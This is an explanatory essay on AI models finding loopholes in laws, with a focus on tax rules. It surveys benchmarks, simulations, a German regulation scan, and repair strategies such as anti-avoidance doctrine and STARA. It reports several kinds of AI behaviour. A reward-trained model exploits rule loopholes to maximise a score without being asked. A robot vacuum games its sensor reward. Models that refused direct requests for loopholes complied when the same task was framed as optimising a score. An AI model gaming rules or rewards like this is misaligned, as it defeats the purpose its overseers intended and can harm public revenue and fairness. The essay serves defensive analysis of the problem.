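Their main example is Australia's citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but some members did not know they were also citizens of another country under that country's law. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example fits the second condition imperfectly, because the High Court had to decide several of the cases, including the deputy prime minister's.

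For the test, lawyers took existing laws and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. One change narrowed a few definitions so that conduct everyone would expect to be illegal became legal. The models had to review the altered law and explain the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10%, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%.

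The test in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) had only nine of these puzzles, from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. Four of them were never solved by any model. The test could have understated the models' ability, because each puzzle accepted only one answer and the models could not search the internet. It could also have overstated their ability, because the lawyers had cut long laws down to the relevant parts. With so few puzzles, the ranking of the models means little.

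### Loopholes that nobody asked for

People can tell an AI to find loopholes, but Schneier worries more about AI that finds them by accident. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* recounts his example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its programmer wanted it to avoid objects and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to hit things without triggering the sensors.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens with laws and other formal rules. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and built a simulation of each. In one, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's conditions. A language model wrote plans without being told to look for loopholes, a second model worked out what each plan would achieve, and training reinforced the plans that scored well. When a plan used a loophole, the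 simulation added a rule against it.

Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, found strategies corresponding to 61% of the amendments that real institutions later made. In the drug-patent simulation, the fixes followed roughly the historical order. The first fix limited repeated delays, later ones dealt with payments to rivals, and some resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

Training explains less of this result than one might assume from the headline figure, because the same model found 54% of the loopholes without the extra training when it had the same number of attempts. Some of the success may also come from memory, since the loopholes were public. Memory cannot explain all of it, though, because the trained model found 52% of the loopholes in 20 settings that the researchers had invented. All of these results come from simulations, where nobody had to persuade a judge.

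The simulation's repairs worked poorly because the new rules often banned the wording or visible result of a scheme but left its mechanism in place. The model then found versions that complied with the new wording, and loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds in the five simulations that ran that long. AI repair agents had made the same kind of mistake in software when they added a check where a program crashed without fixing the cause.

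### What newer models have found

The three scored tests used models from 2024 and 2025 or small open-weight ones, so their results probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. There is little evidence about newer models. In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts reported in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that they had used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded flaws in German law.

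Ringe and Folkerts's case study concerns regulations, which the government issues under powers granted by parliament. Each regulation must cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision outside the cited authority is void. The models found provisions that appear to fail this test. At least one of the regulations had been in force for only a few months, so a check before it took effect could have caught the flaw. Ringe and Folkerts published only flaws that they thought would not cause serious harm if used.

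The examples show that cheap searches can turn up real drafting mistakes, but not how many of the models' suggestions were wrong or how many of the mistakes would let somebody do much harm. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, thinks this kind of hacking is coming but is still in its early stages.

### How legal repair differs from software repair

| | Software flaw | Legal loophole |
|---|---|---|
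| Do people agree that it is a flaw? | Usually, once they have a proof of concept | Often not, and those who profit may defend it |
| Is using it lawful? | Rarely, on somebody else's computer | Often, until a court or lawmaker objects |
| Can anyone test a fix? | Yes, by running the program | Only by argument, or on a simplified model of the law |
| How long does a fix take? | Days to months for most maintained software | Days for some rulings, decades for some amendments |
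| Who may make it? | The maintainer | A legislature, an authorised agency or a court |
| Whom does it protect? | People who install it | Normally everyone the law covers, from one date |

The first difficulty is agreeing on which gaps in the law are flaws. Some are deliberate. For example, tax laws leave words such as "gift" open so that they can cover cases nobody has thought of (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Other gaps begin as accidents, but using them becomes normal practice before anybody closes them. Even when everyone agrees that something is a mistake, it may not be fixed. *Hacking the Tax Code* (Schneier on Security) mentions one such mistake in the 2017 US tax law, which affected military families and still had not been fixed when the piece was written.

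Testing is harder in law than in software because a law does not run on a computer. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated some tax rules into code and let simulated taxpayers look for profitable sequences of actions. But translation takes a lot of work, and it can hide ambiguities in the law. TaxProf Blog (2026) describes an attempt to encode the US rules on profits from selling a home in a program that checks logical statements. Two provisions did not fit together, so the programmer had to choose an interpretation before encoding them. The official tax forms already used one interpretation in this case, but for many other rules nobody has chosen one.

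How quickly a loophole can be closed depends on who has to close it. The same 2017 law limited a deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some homeowners tried to pay their 2018 taxes early to avoid the limit. The IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly would not work. A formal tax regulation takes longer because the public can comment on a draft. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency now receives an overwhelming number of comments, many of them written by AI, so AI can slow a fix even when it isn't used to find loopholes. Some fixes are nearly impossible, such as changing the Australian rule on dual citizens, which would require a referendum.

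Publishing a fix is much safer in law than in software, where it endangers everyone who has not installed it. An amendment needs no installation, so once it takes effect, a tax adviser who reads it learns only about a scheme that no longer works in that country. Advisers can still look for the same gap in other countries' laws, and they can use the scheme between the announcement and the start date. Legislatures can shorten that period by making a tax change apply from the day they announce it.

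### Blocking a scheme without changing the text

A judge can refuse to apply a law in a way its drafters didn't intend, while a computer carries out an instruction whether or not the programmer meant it. In 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory, who had reorganised a company in a way that followed the words of the tax law exactly. The court held that the reorganisation was not the kind of transaction the law was meant to cover, because it had no business purpose except to avoid tax, so the scheme failed without Congress having to change the law.

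Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax reason for it. In 2013, Britain adopted a general anti-avoidance rule that lets the tax authority cancel the advantage from an abusive arrangement that no specific rule covers.

Ordinary software has nothing like this. The closest case is probably from 2016, when most users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to alter its shared record to undo a theft from a faulty smart contract. Supporters of the change had to persuade thousands of people to run new software, and some refused.

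General rules make the law less predictable for honest people, and they work only when somebody notices a scheme. Suppose a scheme saves $100 in tax but would fail in court, and the penalty is 20%. A taxpayer with a 10% chance of an audit gains $100 − 0.1 × $120 = $88 on average, before interest and fees. The scheme loses money on average only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 100/120, or about 83%. If AI makes such schemes cheap enough for people who could never afford a tax lawyer, the government may lose a great deal of revenue even if it wins every case in court.

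Courts may also become a target. *LegalSim* (2025) simulated disputes in which AI agents found legal but harmful tactics, such as using procedure to cause costs and delays. It recommends making scheduling slightly random, checking rules for long sequences of steps that pile up work, and charging more to parties who create excessive burdens. Anti-avoidance rules do little against a legal zero-day, which does its damage before a judge can hear the case.

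### Separation, restricted access and faster repair

Removing the harmful skill looks even less promising in law than in software, because people who want to obey a rule and people who want to get around it both need to know exactly where it stops applying. The legal scholar Scott Shapiro makes the same point about AI tools that help people comply in an interview for TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code & the AI Power Shift* (2026). Refusals are also a weak safeguard. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused when the same task was presented as getting the best score under the rules.

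Restricting access works better for particular findings than for models. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, and offer the rest to researchers who agree to use them against tax avoidance. But they published the apparently new scheme in full, which resembles releasing a software exploit before a fix. Restricting access to capable models would be much harder, since a small open-weight model already found most of the historical loopholes. An AI company would also have no clear reason to turn away a tax adviser whose work is legal.

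Faster repair carries over best to law, especially if it happens before a law takes effect. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares this with Microsoft's use of logical tools to find mistakes in drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, before shipping them. Legislators could have an AI search each draft for loopholes and then ask a lawyer to judge the results. Outsiders could run the same search on a published draft, but they could not use what they found until the law was in force. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing laws as well. Gaps in those laws are harder to fix, because people may already rely on them.

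Governments would need to manage the tools competently. The IRS already has hundreds of uses for AI but has not assessed all of them for risk, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

STARA, a system developed at Stanford University, searches a whole legal code for every provision of a certain kind, as Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe in *What Is the Law?*. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* lists 10,954 requirements in federal law for reports to Congress, over 5,000 of them previously undocumented, with a warning that some entries may be wrong. According to NVIDIA, which supplies AI technology, one research task took two people between 8 and 13.5 hours and cost $3,000, while STARA did it in 20 minutes for 86 cents. STARA looks for outdated provisions, not loopholes, but a government could search existing laws for known kinds of drafting mistake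 in a similar way.

San Francisco used STARA on nearly 16 million words of city laws and resolutions. In 2025 the city attorney proposed deleting or merging 174 required reports, about 36% of those that the city could change by ordinance, according to the Daily Journal. In July 2026 the city's legislators voted seven to four to pass a 362-page ordinance that grew out of the work with Stanford. Mission Local (2026) reports objections that the ordinance was too broad for a single vote and that it changed reporting rules on surveillance. AI had made the provisions easy to find, but the legislators still had to decide which ones the city could do without.
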